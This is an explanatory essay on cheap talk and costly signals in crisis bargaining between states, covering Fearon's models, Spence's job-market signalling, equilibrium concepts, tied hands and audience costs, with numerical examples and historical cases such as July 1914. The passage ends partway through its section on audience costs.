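# Cheap talk and costly signals in crisis bargaining, and what they imply for AI agents that can only communicate

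## Crises, private information and the basic terms of signalling

In crisis bargaining, two sides in a dispute, usually states, can settle, back down or fight, and each would prefer some settlements to fighting. Neither knows for certain the other's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than concede. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, studies when a statement or action can reveal resolve. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A costly signal is a statement or action whose cost to the sender depends on what kind of sender it is, or on what it does next, so that not every sender would choose it. Governments can use both, but an AI agent that negotiates by text and cannot act in any other way may be limited to cheap talk.

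### The bargaining range

The theory starts from the puzzle of why two sides go to war when fighting destroys things they both value. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most standard explanations of war never address this puzzle. Showing that a leader expected to gain more from a war than they would lose does not explain why the war happened, because some bargain should have given that leader at least as much without the fighting.

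The argument has a simple formal version. Let x be state A's share of whatever is in dispute, say a stretch of territory, with x running from 0 to 1. State B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. War is then worth p - cA to A and 1 - p - cB to B. If both value a share at its face value, A prefers any x above p - cA to fighting, and B prefers to keep 1 - x whenever x is below p + cB. Both therefore prefer peace at every x in the interval

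(p - cA, p + cB)

which is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, so in this simple case the range exists whenever fighting costs anything at all. The costs here are relative to the stakes. A state that cares a great deal about the territory has a low c even if it expects heavy casualties, and a low c is what high resolve amounts to in this model.

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Or they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

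The result depends on three assumptions. Leaders must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must value a certain half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the thing in dispute must be divisible. Fearon thought indivisibility rarely explained war, although this last assumption looks the weakest because some things, such as a throne, can't be split. States can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where leaders cannot split an issue, Fearon suspected that the reason is usually domestic politics more than the issue itself.

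### Private resolve and the incentive to exaggerate it

One possible reason rational leaders miss the range is optimism. If both people in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. But two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of their chances, a principle Fearon took from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not.

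Private knowledge of resolve can cause a war even when both sides agree on each side's chance of winning. In Fearon's simplest model, A takes a share of the disputed good, and B either accepts this or fights. If A knew B's cost of fighting, cB, it would take exactly p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning. That is the most B would tolerate, so there would be no war. The risk of war arises when A doesn't know cB. In an illustration with numbers that are not Fearon's, p is 0.5, A's own cost is 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. B would accept A taking 0.5 whatever its cost, but A does best on average by taking 0.65. B then fights if its cost is below 0.15, which happens 37.5% of the time, and A still averages about 0.556. A therefore rationally risks war, even though there is always a peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting.

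A could ask B what it would fight over, but B wants A to believe that it will fight whether or not it actually would, because A will then demand less. Fearon showed that in this model a costless announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A does not choose its demands at random.

Fearon found the pattern in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government could not accept military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would want to look resolute whether it was or not. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Germany also hid its position. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed how firmly Germany stood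 behind Austria, because he did not want his country to look like the aggressor, and he avoided pointed questions about what Britain would do. Fearon suggested that the British foreign secretary, Grey, may therefore have failed to see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing off had become harder for both Austria and Germany.

Truthful states face this problem too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) pointed out that a side may be desperate for its opponent to know the truth and still have no means of conveying it. He compared it to a prisoner under torture for secrets he does not have, who can say nothing that a man with secrets would not also say. A resolute state in a crisis has the same difficulty, because its true statement sounds just like an irresolute state's bluff.

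Military strength can be just as hard to communicate, for a slightly different reason. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew far more about the quality of its largely untested army. Telling the Russians this would have achieved nothing, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon was more cautious about this mechanism than about resolve. He noted that nobody had yet worked out its theory. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side refused to back down, although leaders revise their beliefs about an opponent's resolve all the time.

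The other main cause of war Fearon identifies is the commitment problem. Both sides may know everything that matters, but neither can rely on the other to keep a bargain, for instance because one of them is about to grow stronger.

### Where the ideas came from

Schelling treated most conflicts as bargaining situations, in which each side's success depends on what the other decides to do. He also drew the contrast on which the later theory rests, writing that "Talk can be cheap when moves are not." A move can bring costs and risks or close off later choices, so it provides evidence that speech does not. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that his related idea of commitment, that a bargainer can gain by giving up its own freedom to retreat, came to him in graduate school, when he had read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. In 1970 the political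 scientist Robert Jervis developed this work further in *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. He distinguished signals, which a state can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the state's make-up to fake. According to Jack Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, scholars now commonly call these cheap talk and costly signals. The economist Michael Spence built the formal model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where he borrowed Jervis's two terms and thanked Schelling for pointing him to new problems. Spence used the terms differently, which can confuse anyone who reads both writers. His signals are things a person can change at some cost, such as education, and his indices are things a person cannot change, such as age.

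### The island example

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a defender holds an island that a challenger wants. The challenger first decides whether to challenge or stay away. If it challenges, the defender either yields or fights.

The defender is one of two types, meaning possible versions of a player that the other side cannot tell apart by observation. The island is worth 1 to a resolute defender and 0.4 to an irresolute one. Either type would win a war with probability 0.5 and would lose 0.3 from the fighting, whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 - 0.3 = 0.2 to the resolute type and 0.5 × 0.4 - 0.3 = -0.1 to the irresolute type. Yielding is worth 0 to either, so if challenged, a resolute defender fights and an irresolute one gives up the island.

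| Outcome | Resolute defender | Irresolute defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays away | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Challenger comes, defender yields | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Challenger comes, defender fights | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.5 |

The defender knows its own type. The challenger has only a prior, meaning the belief it holds before it sees any signal, and its prior is that the defender is resolute with probability 0.3. With nothing more to go on, a challenge brings it 0.5 with probability 0.7 and -0.5 with probability 0.3:

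0.7 × 0.5 - 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2

The challenger gets 0 from staying away, so it challenges, and the result is war 30% of the time. More generally, if the challenger believes the defender is resolute with probability m, a challenge is worth 0.5 - m, so it challenges when m is below 0.5 and stays away when m is above 0.5. A signal can protect the island only if it raises the challenger's belief from 0.3 to at least 0.5.

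Suppose instead that the challenger could see the defender's type. It would leave resolute defenders alone and take the island from irresolute ones, and there would be no war. Its average payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.35, and the resolute defender's from 0.2 to 1. The irresolute defender would still get 0, so nobody would be worse off than under silence. But an irresolute defender that passed for resolute would keep an island worth 0.4 to it, and this temptation prevents honest disclosure.

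Private resolve can cause war in this example only because the two sides cannot divide the island. If they could, and each part were worth its proportion of the whole, the challenger could demand just under four fifths, and both types of defender would accept that rather than fight. The challenger would gain almost 0.4 for certain, compared with an average of 0.2 from demanding everything, so there would be no war even though it did not know the defender's type. With other payoffs, private resolve can cause war even over divisible stakes, as the demand for 0.65 in Fearon's model showed.

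### Beliefs and equilibria

Now let the defender do something before the challenger decides, such as sending a message or moving a fleet. After seeing this, the challenger holds a posterior, which is its belief about the defender's type in the light of the signal. Bayes' rule gives the number: take the probability that a resolute defender sends the signal, and divide it by the probability that a defender of any type sends it. Suppose that resolute defenders always send the signal and irresolute ones send it one time in five. The posterior is then

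0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

and the challenger stays away. But can this last? If the signal costs nothing and keeps the challenger away, an irresolute defender has no reason to send it only one time in five. It will send it every time, the posterior will fall back to 0.3, and the challenger will come after all.

Game theorists therefore look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to a signal that nobody sends in the equilibrium, so beliefs about that signal are partly free, and the equilibrium can depend on them.

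In Spence's model of the job market, the outcome can depend heavily on what employers believe. Half of the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling does not affect what a worker produces, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose employers believe that workers with at least 1.5 units produce 2 and that the rest produce 1, and pay them accordingly. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 - 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 paid to workers without schooling. A less productive worker would end up with only 2 - 1.5 = 0.5, and so gets no schooling. The employers' beliefs are therefore correct. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals and the signal reveals the type.

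With the same workers and the same threshold, employers might instead believe that people without schooling are a mixture of both kinds, and pay them the average, 1.5. Studying still nets a productive worker only 1.25, so nobody studies, and the employers' belief is correct. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. Because nobody graduates, employers never get to test their beliefs about graduates. An informative signal can leave everyone who sends it worse off. With these numbers, even the productive workers do better when nobody studies, since they get 1.5 instead of the 1.25 they net by proving themselves.

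The semi-separating equilibrium lies between these two. One type sometimes imitates the other, so the signal is informative but not conclusive. Branislav Slantchev works through an example in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), using a crisis game where the *challenger* has the private information. Victory is worth 10 to either side, giving in is worth -10 and the status quo is worth 0. If the defender resists, a tough challenger will fight, with a payoff of -1 to itself and -15 to the defender, while a weak one will back down. The defender therefore does better by resisting unless it is at least 80% sure that the challenger is tough. Suppose half of all challengers are tough. In equilibrium, the tough ones always escalate and the weak ones do so one time in four. After seeing escalation, the defender's posterior probability that the challenger is tough is 0.5 / (0.5 +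 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8, which makes it indifferent between resisting and giving in. It resists half the time, which makes a weak challenger indifferent between bluffing and accepting the status quo. War occurs in a quarter of all cases, although every player prefers the status quo to fighting. If the defender knew the challenger's type, there would be no war.

In a babbling equilibrium, a special case of cheap talk, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, because a sender who will be ignored has no reason to prefer one message to another, and the receiver has no reason to heed messages that are unrelated to what the sender knows. In the island example, the challenger comes even if the defender promises to fight to the last man.

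## Why a costless claim of resolve is weak evidence

Bayes' rule has a second form, in odds, that shows how much a message is worth as evidence. The odds that a defender is resolute are the probability that it is resolute divided by the probability that it is not. Once the defender has sent a message,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how often resolute defenders send that message, divided by how often irresolute ones do. A solemn vow to fight therefore counts for nothing if irresolute defenders make it just as often.

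In the island example, the challenger's prior belief that the defender is resolute is 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. The challenger stays away only if that belief reaches 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, so a message can deter it only if resolute defenders are at least 7/3 times as likely to send the message as irresolute ones. The signal sent by all resolute defenders and a fifth of irresolute ones had a ratio of 5, well above that threshold. Suppose instead that all resolute defenders and 95% of irresolute ones say "I will fight". The ratio is then about 1.05, and the challenger's belief rises only from 0.3 to 0.31. The claim is weak evidence because nearly every defender makes it. The challenger would learn much more from silence, since only an irresolute defender would ever keep quiet.

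### Why both types of defender say the same thing

Let q be the probability that the challenger comes after hearing a message. Sending that message is worth 1 - 0.8q to a resolute defender and 0.4 - 0.4q to an irresolute one. Both values fall as q rises, so both types want to send the message with the lowest q. If "I will fight" keeps the challenger away even slightly more often than any other message, both types always say it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the challenger's belief stays at 0.3 and the challenger comes.

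Irresolute defenders have no reason to bluff only some of the time, unlike the weak challengers in Slantchev's example. Suppose they say "I will fight" three times in seven and otherwise admit that they will yield. A challenger that hears "I will fight" then puts the probability that the defender is resolute at exactly 0.5. That leaves it indifferent between coming and staying away, so it might come half the time. If it does, bluffing brings an irresolute defender 0.2 on average and honesty brings nothing, so the defender would bluff every time. Slantchev's weak challengers held back because they lost 10 when the defender resisted and they had to back down, but an irresolute defender whose bluff fails loses only the island, which it would have lost anyway.

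A message can still convey information, but only if it doesn't change what the challenger does. If the challenger will go ahead regardless, an irresolute defender gets 0 whatever it says, so it may as well bluff three times in seven. The challenger's belief that the defender is resolute then rises to 0.5 after a claim of resolve and falls to 0 otherwise, and it goes ahead in both cases. No equilibrium deters the challenger. Its beliefs after the various messages must average out to its prior of 0.3, so at least one message leaves its belief at 0.3 or lower, and after that message it certainly goes ahead. No defender would send that message if another one worked better, so the challenger must go ahead after all of them.

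### Fearon's demand game

The disputed good does not have to be indivisible, as the island was, for talk to fail. Talk also fails in Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it game, where the two states can divide the good at any point.

This is the same model as before, in which A demands a share x without knowing B's cost of war, cB. Accepting leaves B with 1 - x and fighting is worth 1 - p - cB, where p is A's chance of winning, so B fights whenever cB is less than x - p. If H(x - p) is the probability that B's cost is below x - p, A's expected payoff is

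H(x - p) × (p - cA) + (1 - H(x - p)) × x

The first term is what A gets from war, and the second is what it gets when B accepts. The numbers here are the same as in the earlier illustration, with p at 0.5 and B's cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, except that A's cost of war is now 0.2 instead of 0.1.

| A's demand | Probability of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
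| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.519 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.525 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.519 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.300 |

The best demand is 0.6, and war follows a quarter of the time. A slightly higher demand would bring A a little more from every type of B that accepts. It would also push the types at the margin into war, and with each of them A's payoff would drop from 0.6 to 0.3. At 0.6 the gain and the loss balance. The general condition, with h for the density of B's costs, is

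h(x - p) / (1 - H(x - p)) = 1 / (x - p + cA)

and with these numbers both sides equal 1/0.3. Fearon assumes that the left-hand side never falls as x rises, which ensures that A has only one best demand. With B's costs spread in this way, A would avoid all risk of war only if its own cost were 0.4 or more.

If A knew B's cost, it would demand exactly 0.5 + cB, which averages 0.7, and never fight. A would therefore gain a good deal from an honest answer, but B would not. If B's cost is 0.3, it keeps 0.4 when A demands 0.6, but would keep only 0.2 if A knew its cost.

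### Adding a round of free speech

Now let B say anything it likes about its interests, at no cost, before A chooses its demand.

Suppose A demanded 0.55 from a defender that called the territory "vital" and 0.7 from one that called it "negotiable". A defender whose cost of fighting is 0.3 would accept either demand, but it would keep 0.45 after saying "vital" and only 0.3 after saying "negotiable". It therefore says "vital", as does every other defender with a cost above 0.2. Only those defenders would accept a demand for 0.7, so any defender that says "negotiable" would reject it and fight. Fighting is worth 0.3 to A, which could get 0.5 for certain by demanding 0.5. A would therefore never demand 0.7 after hearing "negotiable", so this pair of demands cannot be part of an equilibrium.

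Fearon's proof generalizes this argument. A can always secure p by demanding it, since every type of B accepts that demand, while war gives A only p - cA. So A never answers a message with a demand that is sure to cause war. Now suppose A answers two messages with different demands. At least one type of B that sends the message with the higher demand must accept it, since otherwise war would be certain. But that type would do better by sending the other message and accepting the lower demand. A must therefore answer every message that B sends in equilibrium with the same demand.

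This demand must be A's best reply to each message, given the types that send it. The groups of types sending each message together make up the original population of defenders, so a demand that is best against every group is also best against the whole population. Only 0.6 is best against the whole population, so A demands 0.6 whatever the message. The same types fight as before, and the risk of war is still 25%.

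Fearon noted that his proof of this result covers only equilibria in which A does not choose at random among demands. He suspected that the result holds without this restriction and had found no counterexample, but could not prove it. All defenders prefer a lower demand to a higher one, but they can disagree about gambles, which may give them reason to send different messages. Suppose the choice is between a certain demand of 0.55 and an even chance of 0.5 or 0.7. A defender with a cost of 0.05 prefers the gamble, because it would fight over 0.7 and so gets 0.475 on average instead of 0.45. A defender with a cost of 0.3 prefers the certain demand, because it gets 0.45 instead of an average of 0.4.

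The other limit is that messages can change A's beliefs as long as they don't change its demand. Suppose that defenders with a cost below 0.05 say "vital" 80% of the time, and all the others say it half the time. The risk of war is then about 30% after "vital" and 19% otherwise, so A learns something. But A's best demand is still 0.6 in both cases, so no defender has a reason to change what it says. The overall risk of war is 25%, the same as without the messages.

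### What does not follow

Cheap talk can still be informative. The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, blamed the view that it is always meaningless on a verbal confusion. Talk is cheap because it has no direct effect on payoffs, but it affects them indirectly whenever somebody acts on it. In their example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. It wants her in the demanding job only if her ability is high, and only she knows whether it is. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding job is worth 0. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 to her and the undemanding job is worth 1. Sally tells Rayco the truth because a lie would get her the job that is worth nothing to her.

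Suppose instead that the demanding job is better paid and is worth 2 to Sally even if her ability is low. She then claims high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco learns nothing from what she says. Her claim is costless in both versions, but here it is uninformative because both types of Sally want the same response. Defenders who claim to be resolute have the same problem.

A babbling equilibrium exists in both versions. Farrell and Rabin called it absurd in the first, where Sally has no reason to lie, so Rayco has no reason to ignore her plain English. They argued that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On the island, asking this doesn't help the challenger tell the two types of defender apart, because both want it to believe the same thing.

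A costless claim can still be true. When every defender on the island says "I will fight", 30% of them mean it, so the challenger should keep its prior belief that the defender is resolute with probability 0.3. To lower that belief, it would need evidence that irresolute defenders make the claim *more* often than resolute ones. If 60% of defenders were resolute, the claim would be true 60% of the time but would still give the challenger no new information. The challenger would stay away because of its prior.

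Leaders can see this problem both when they receive warnings and when they give them. In July 1914, when Germans were discounting Russian warnings, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that Germany would not be believed either. According to Fearon, he told his assistant that France and Britain might back Russia without really believing "that for us mobilization means war", and take it for a bluff.

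### How far the result extends

Later work has tested how much of this depends on the details of Fearon's game. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) analyses a smaller version in which the responding state's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the demanding state's is 0.1. The demanding state can ask for p + 0.1, which both types accept, or for p + 0.5, which only the high-cost type accepts. The larger demand yields p + 0.2 on average, so the state makes it, and war follows half the time. Talk doesn't change this outcome, even if the states can randomise. This settles Fearon's open question for this example, but not in general.

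Fey and Ramsay proved that a mediator doesn't help when what each side doesn't know is the other's cost of war. Their result applies to a mediator that learns only what the two sides choose to say, can't alter the bargaining and can't impose a settlement. Every outcome such a mediator can achieve is one the two sides could also reach by talking directly. An irresolute state has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its opponent if it expects the mediator to pass its confession on. If the mediator passes nothing on, the state may confess, but its opponent learns nothing.

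The harder part of the proof deals with mediators that randomise their advice. The two sides can imitate such a mediator by simultaneously announcing their types and a random number each. The fractional part of the two numbers' sum gives them a lottery that neither can rig. Fey and Ramsay noted that other researchers had reached different results for disputes where the uncertainty is about each side's chance of winning.

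A mediator with its own sources can give both sides information that does not depend on what either has told it. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates brought both governments findings from US intelligence and war games about what a war would do to them. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only carried information, without such sources, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. That fits the theorem, although failing to find a significant effect is weaker evidence than measuring an effect of zero would be.

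Real crises have no fixed order of moves, so a result about one game may not apply to them. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore looked for results that hold under any bargaining procedure in which either side can always choose war over a settlement. They used the revelation principle, a theorem of game theory which shows that for any equilibrium of any such procedure, there is a simpler game with the same outcome in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. Whatever is impossible in all these simpler games is therefore impossible under every such procedure, however many rounds of talk it includes.

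They found that unknown costs of war don't always create a risk of war, contrary to the usual view. In the numerical example, if an arbitrator offers each side half of the good, both prefer this to fighting, whatever B's cost is, so there is no war. The risk in Fearon's game arises because A makes the demand, and A would rather risk demanding 0.6, which gives it 0.525 on average, than settle for 0.5.

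But such a peace cannot depend on resolve. Fey and Ramsay showed that if the costs of war can be as low as zero and war never occurs, every type of a state must expect the same settlement, equal to its chance of winning. Otherwise, a type with a worse settlement would imitate one with a better settlement, since doing so would carry no risk of war. Resolute types can therefore do better than irresolute ones only if there is some chance of war. The same incentive to imitate underlies Fearon's cheap-talk result, and Fey and Ramsay showed that it operates under every bargaining procedure. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) extends the finding to leaders who are penalized at home for making threats they do not carry out. Even then, a settlement that always avoids war cannot vary with leaders' private information.

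Peace is harder to guarantee when the states know each other's costs of war but not each other's strength. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and only B knows what it is. Under Fey and Ramsay's formula, no procedure can rule out war if the two sides' costs add up to less than 0.2. The strongest type of B needs generous terms to keep the peace, and every weaker type would claim the same terms. With costs this low, giving those terms to every type would leave A with less than it expects from fighting.

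Fearon's game also makes silence more likely than it need be, because a resolute defender gains nothing even when A believes it. A defender whose cost of fighting is 0.05 fights a demand for 0.6 and gets 0.45. If A knew that cost, A would demand 0.55, which also leaves the defender with 0.45. Wolton (2018) showed in *Signaling in the Shadow of Conflict* that in games of this kind even a costly signal reveals nothing, provided that the sender bears the cost before the offer and that the possible outcomes of the war do not depend on the offer. A resolute sender has no reason to bear that cost, since being believed brings it no benefit.

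The chapter *The Scope of Demands* changes this feature. In a model close to Fearon's, it shows that larger demands can convey resolve under certain conditions, including that both sides share the gains from avoiding war. So communication fails in Fearon's game partly because A can make a final demand. But talk also fails on the island, where a resolute defender would gain 0.8 if the challenger believed its claim, because an irresolute defender can make the same claim at no cost.

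Talk can be useful even when both sides have private information. Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007), in *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied a different situation, in which two players exchange messages and then act simultaneously, for instance by deciding how much to spend on arms or on a shared project. Each has a private target, and how close it gets depends on its own action and, to some degree, on the other's. If the players can choose any action, including negative ones, they can almost always honestly reveal all their private information, because each can adjust its own action to cancel out the other's. But this honesty is fragile, since a player that can do this is indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

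When actions cannot fall below zero, whether honest communication is possible depends on how the two sides' actions interact. If one side's contribution replaces the other's and neither has too strong an effect on the other, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. A player that wants the other to do less would always exaggerate how much it plans to do itself. If each side's action leads the other to do more, as in an arms race, full honesty remains possible as long as the reactions are not too strong. If there is also an upper limit on what each side can do, full honesty may no longer be possible.

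The effect of cheap talk also depends on what the two sides are uncertain about. In *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, cheap talk can bring about peace when the uncertainty is about which policy a state most prefers.

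## How costs make a signal informative

Talk fails on the island because both types of defender want to send the same message and nothing stops them. If sending it were costly, an irresolute defender might decide not to. But the challenger would still learn nothing if both types were willing to send the message despite the cost, or if neither was.

### The single-crossing condition

Suppose a signal costs the defender k, and let q again be the probability that the challenger comes after seeing it. Sending the signal gives a resolute defender an expected payoff of 1 - 0.8q - k and an irresolute one 0.4 - 0.4q - k. A challenge lowers the resolute defender's payoff by twice as much. To make a challenge ten percentage points less likely, a resolute defender would therefore accept a cost of up to 0.08, while an irresolute one would accept only up to 0.04.

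This is an instance of the single-crossing condition, under which the resolute type will always accept a higher cost than the irresolute type for the same improvement in the challenger's response. (The name comes from a graph of cost against response. A curve joining points that one type likes equally crosses any such curve for the other type at most once.) A signal with a fixed cost is therefore worth more, net of that cost, to the resolute type. There may then be a cost that only the resolute type will accept. Resolute defenders also had more to gain when talk was free, but they could not show it because k was fixed at zero.

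A signal can also cost some types of sender more than others. In Spence's job market model, schooling costs the more productive workers half as much as the less productive ones. Slantchev gives the example of a ten-year warranty, which is cheap for a manufacturer whose cars rarely break down and very expensive for one whose cars often do.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one the defender pays when it sends the signal, whatever happens afterwards. In the pure case, the spending has no effect on a war or on what either side gets from one, so the defender might as well burn money. Real examples are hard to find. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev offers the American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War as a possible example. They were expensive and would not have changed the outcome of an all-out nuclear war, so their main purpose may have been to show that the United States was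 committed to defending Europe.

In the island example, an irresolute defender gets 0.4 if the challenger stays away and 0 if it comes, so it will accept a cost of at most 0.4 for a signal that works. A resolute defender gets 1 instead of 0.2, so it will accept a cost of up to 0.8. Any cost between 0.4 and 0.8 can separate the two types. At a cost of 0.5, for example, the resolute defender signals and ends up with 0.5. An irresolute defender would end up with -0.1 if it signaled, so it does not signal and loses the island. The challenger knows which type it faces, and there is no war.

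If the signal costs only 0.2, an irresolute defender is tempted to bluff. It can't signal every time, because the challenger would then learn nothing and challenge anyway. In equilibrium it bluffs three times in seven, which again brings the challenger's belief to 0.5 and leaves it indifferent. The challenger then stays away half the time, so a bluff gains the irresolute defender 0.4 half the time, or 0.2 on average, which equals the cost of the signal. This equilibrium couldn't hold when talk was free, because a bluff that worked even occasionally brought a gain at no cost.

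| Cost of signal | Irresolute defenders who signal | Challenger comes after signal | Risk of war | Resolute defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 100% | 30% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 3 in 7 | 75% | 22.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 3 in 7 | 50% | 15% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 3 in 7 | 25% | 7.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | none | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | none | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | none | 0% | 0% | 0.3 |

Between 0 and 0.4, a higher signal cost makes the challenger stay away more often, because a bluff has to succeed more often to be worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce bluffing. The resolute defender gains more from the challenger staying away than it loses to the higher cost. Any cost above 0.4 is wasted. The challenger's average payoff is 0.2 when the signal costs less than 0.4, the same as with no signal, and 0.35 once the signal separates the types.

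The same thing happens in Slantchev's crisis game from the first section when escalation is costly. Suppose escalating costs a tough challenger 5. If it costs a weak challenger 11, more than the 10 that victory is worth, weak challengers never escalate and there is no war. If it costs a weak challenger 7, weak challengers still bluff 25% of the time, as they did when escalation was free. But the defender now resists only 15% of the time instead of 50%, so the risk of war falls from 25% to 7.5%.

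### The intuitive criterion

Even at a cost of 0.5, the island game has a second equilibrium in which nobody signals. If the challenger believes that any defender who signals is irresolute, it will challenge anyway, so no defender gains by signaling. Since nobody sends the signal, the belief is never contradicted, and Bayes' rule cannot rule it out.

But that belief is odd, because an irresolute defender could not gain by signalling. It gets 0 by keeping quiet, and would get 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1 even if the signal worked. A resolute defender gets 0.2 by keeping quiet and would get 0.5 if the signal worked. So a challenger that unexpectedly saw the signal should conclude that the defender is resolute, and stay away. A resolute defender that expected this would send the signal, so the silent equilibrium would not hold. This test is the intuitive criterion, which the economists In-Koo Cho and David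 Kreps proposed in 1987. It rejects an equilibrium if some type would gain by departing from it once the receiver ruled out every type that could not gain from that departure, whatever the receiver believed.

The criterion does not rule out silence when the signal costs 0.2, because an irresolute defender could gain from sending it, so the challenger may reasonably suspect anyone who does. If the defender can choose how much to spend, though, the criterion leaves only one outcome, in which the resolute defender spends 0.4 and irresolute defenders spend nothing. In any equilibrium where the resolute defender ends up with less than 0.6, it could instead spend slightly more than 0.4, which no irresolute defender would ever do, and end up with almost 0.6.

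### Tied hands

A defender can also tie its hands, which means sending a signal that costs nothing now but makes backing down later costly. The usual example is a public pledge. If a defender pledges to fight for the island and then yields, it incurs a penalty a. A resolute defender would fight anyway, so it never incurs this penalty.

An irresolute defender that has made the pledge gets -a if it yields and -0.1 if it fights, so it fights if the penalty a is above 0.1. The challenger would then face a war with either type, which is worth -0.5 to it, so it stays away. Both types therefore make the pledge. The challenger still believes that the defender is resolute with probability 0.3, so it has learned nothing from the pledge. The pledge still protects the island completely, because it changes what the irresolute defender would do if challenged. Neither type incurs the penalty, and the two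 types keep their full payoffs of 1 and 0.4.

In general, a defender that values the island at v, wins with probability p and loses c from the fighting will fight if pv - c is greater than -a, or in other words if

v > (c - a) / p

When p is 0.5 and c is 0.3, a defender that has made no pledge would fight only if it values the island at more than 0.6. A penalty of 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.4, which is the irresolute type's value for the island.

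A smaller penalty still makes a pledge slightly informative, but the pledge deters very little. If the penalty for yielding after a pledge is 0.05, an irresolute defender still yields when challenged, and a failed bluff leaves it worse off. It bluffs three times in seven, and the challenger goes ahead after a pledge eight times in nine. The risk of war falls only from 30% to about 27%.

At the other extreme, a side can remove its line of retreat. Slantchev recounts how Hernán Cortés had nine of his twelve ships run aground off Mexico, so that his men could not sail home to Cuba and would have to follow him inland. Cutting off retreat is dangerous if the opponent fails to notice, and Slantchev doubts that governments do it often, since leaders in a crisis prefer to keep their options open.

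### Audience costs

An audience cost is the penalty that observers, usually at home, impose on a leader who makes a threat and doesn't carry it out. Voters might think, for instance, that the leader has damaged the nation's honour or is incompetent. Slantchev gives an early example. In 1494 Piero de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, loudly opposed the French king's march through Tuscany and then secretly gave in to him. The Florentines banished his family and put a price on his head, but then submitted to the king anyway.

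*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) builds a theory of crises around these costs. It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer a leader has held out in public, the more backing down costs.

*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) sets out the game in full. In a numerical version of it, the prize is worth 1 to each state, and a war would leave each with -2. State 1's audience costs rise by 0.2 a day and state 2's by 0.1. After ten days, state 1 would rather fight than back down, while state 2 reaches that point only after twenty. If both states know all this, state 2 concedes immediately, because state 1 has no reason to give up before the tenth day and never will after it, so waiting would only increase state 2's audience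 costs.

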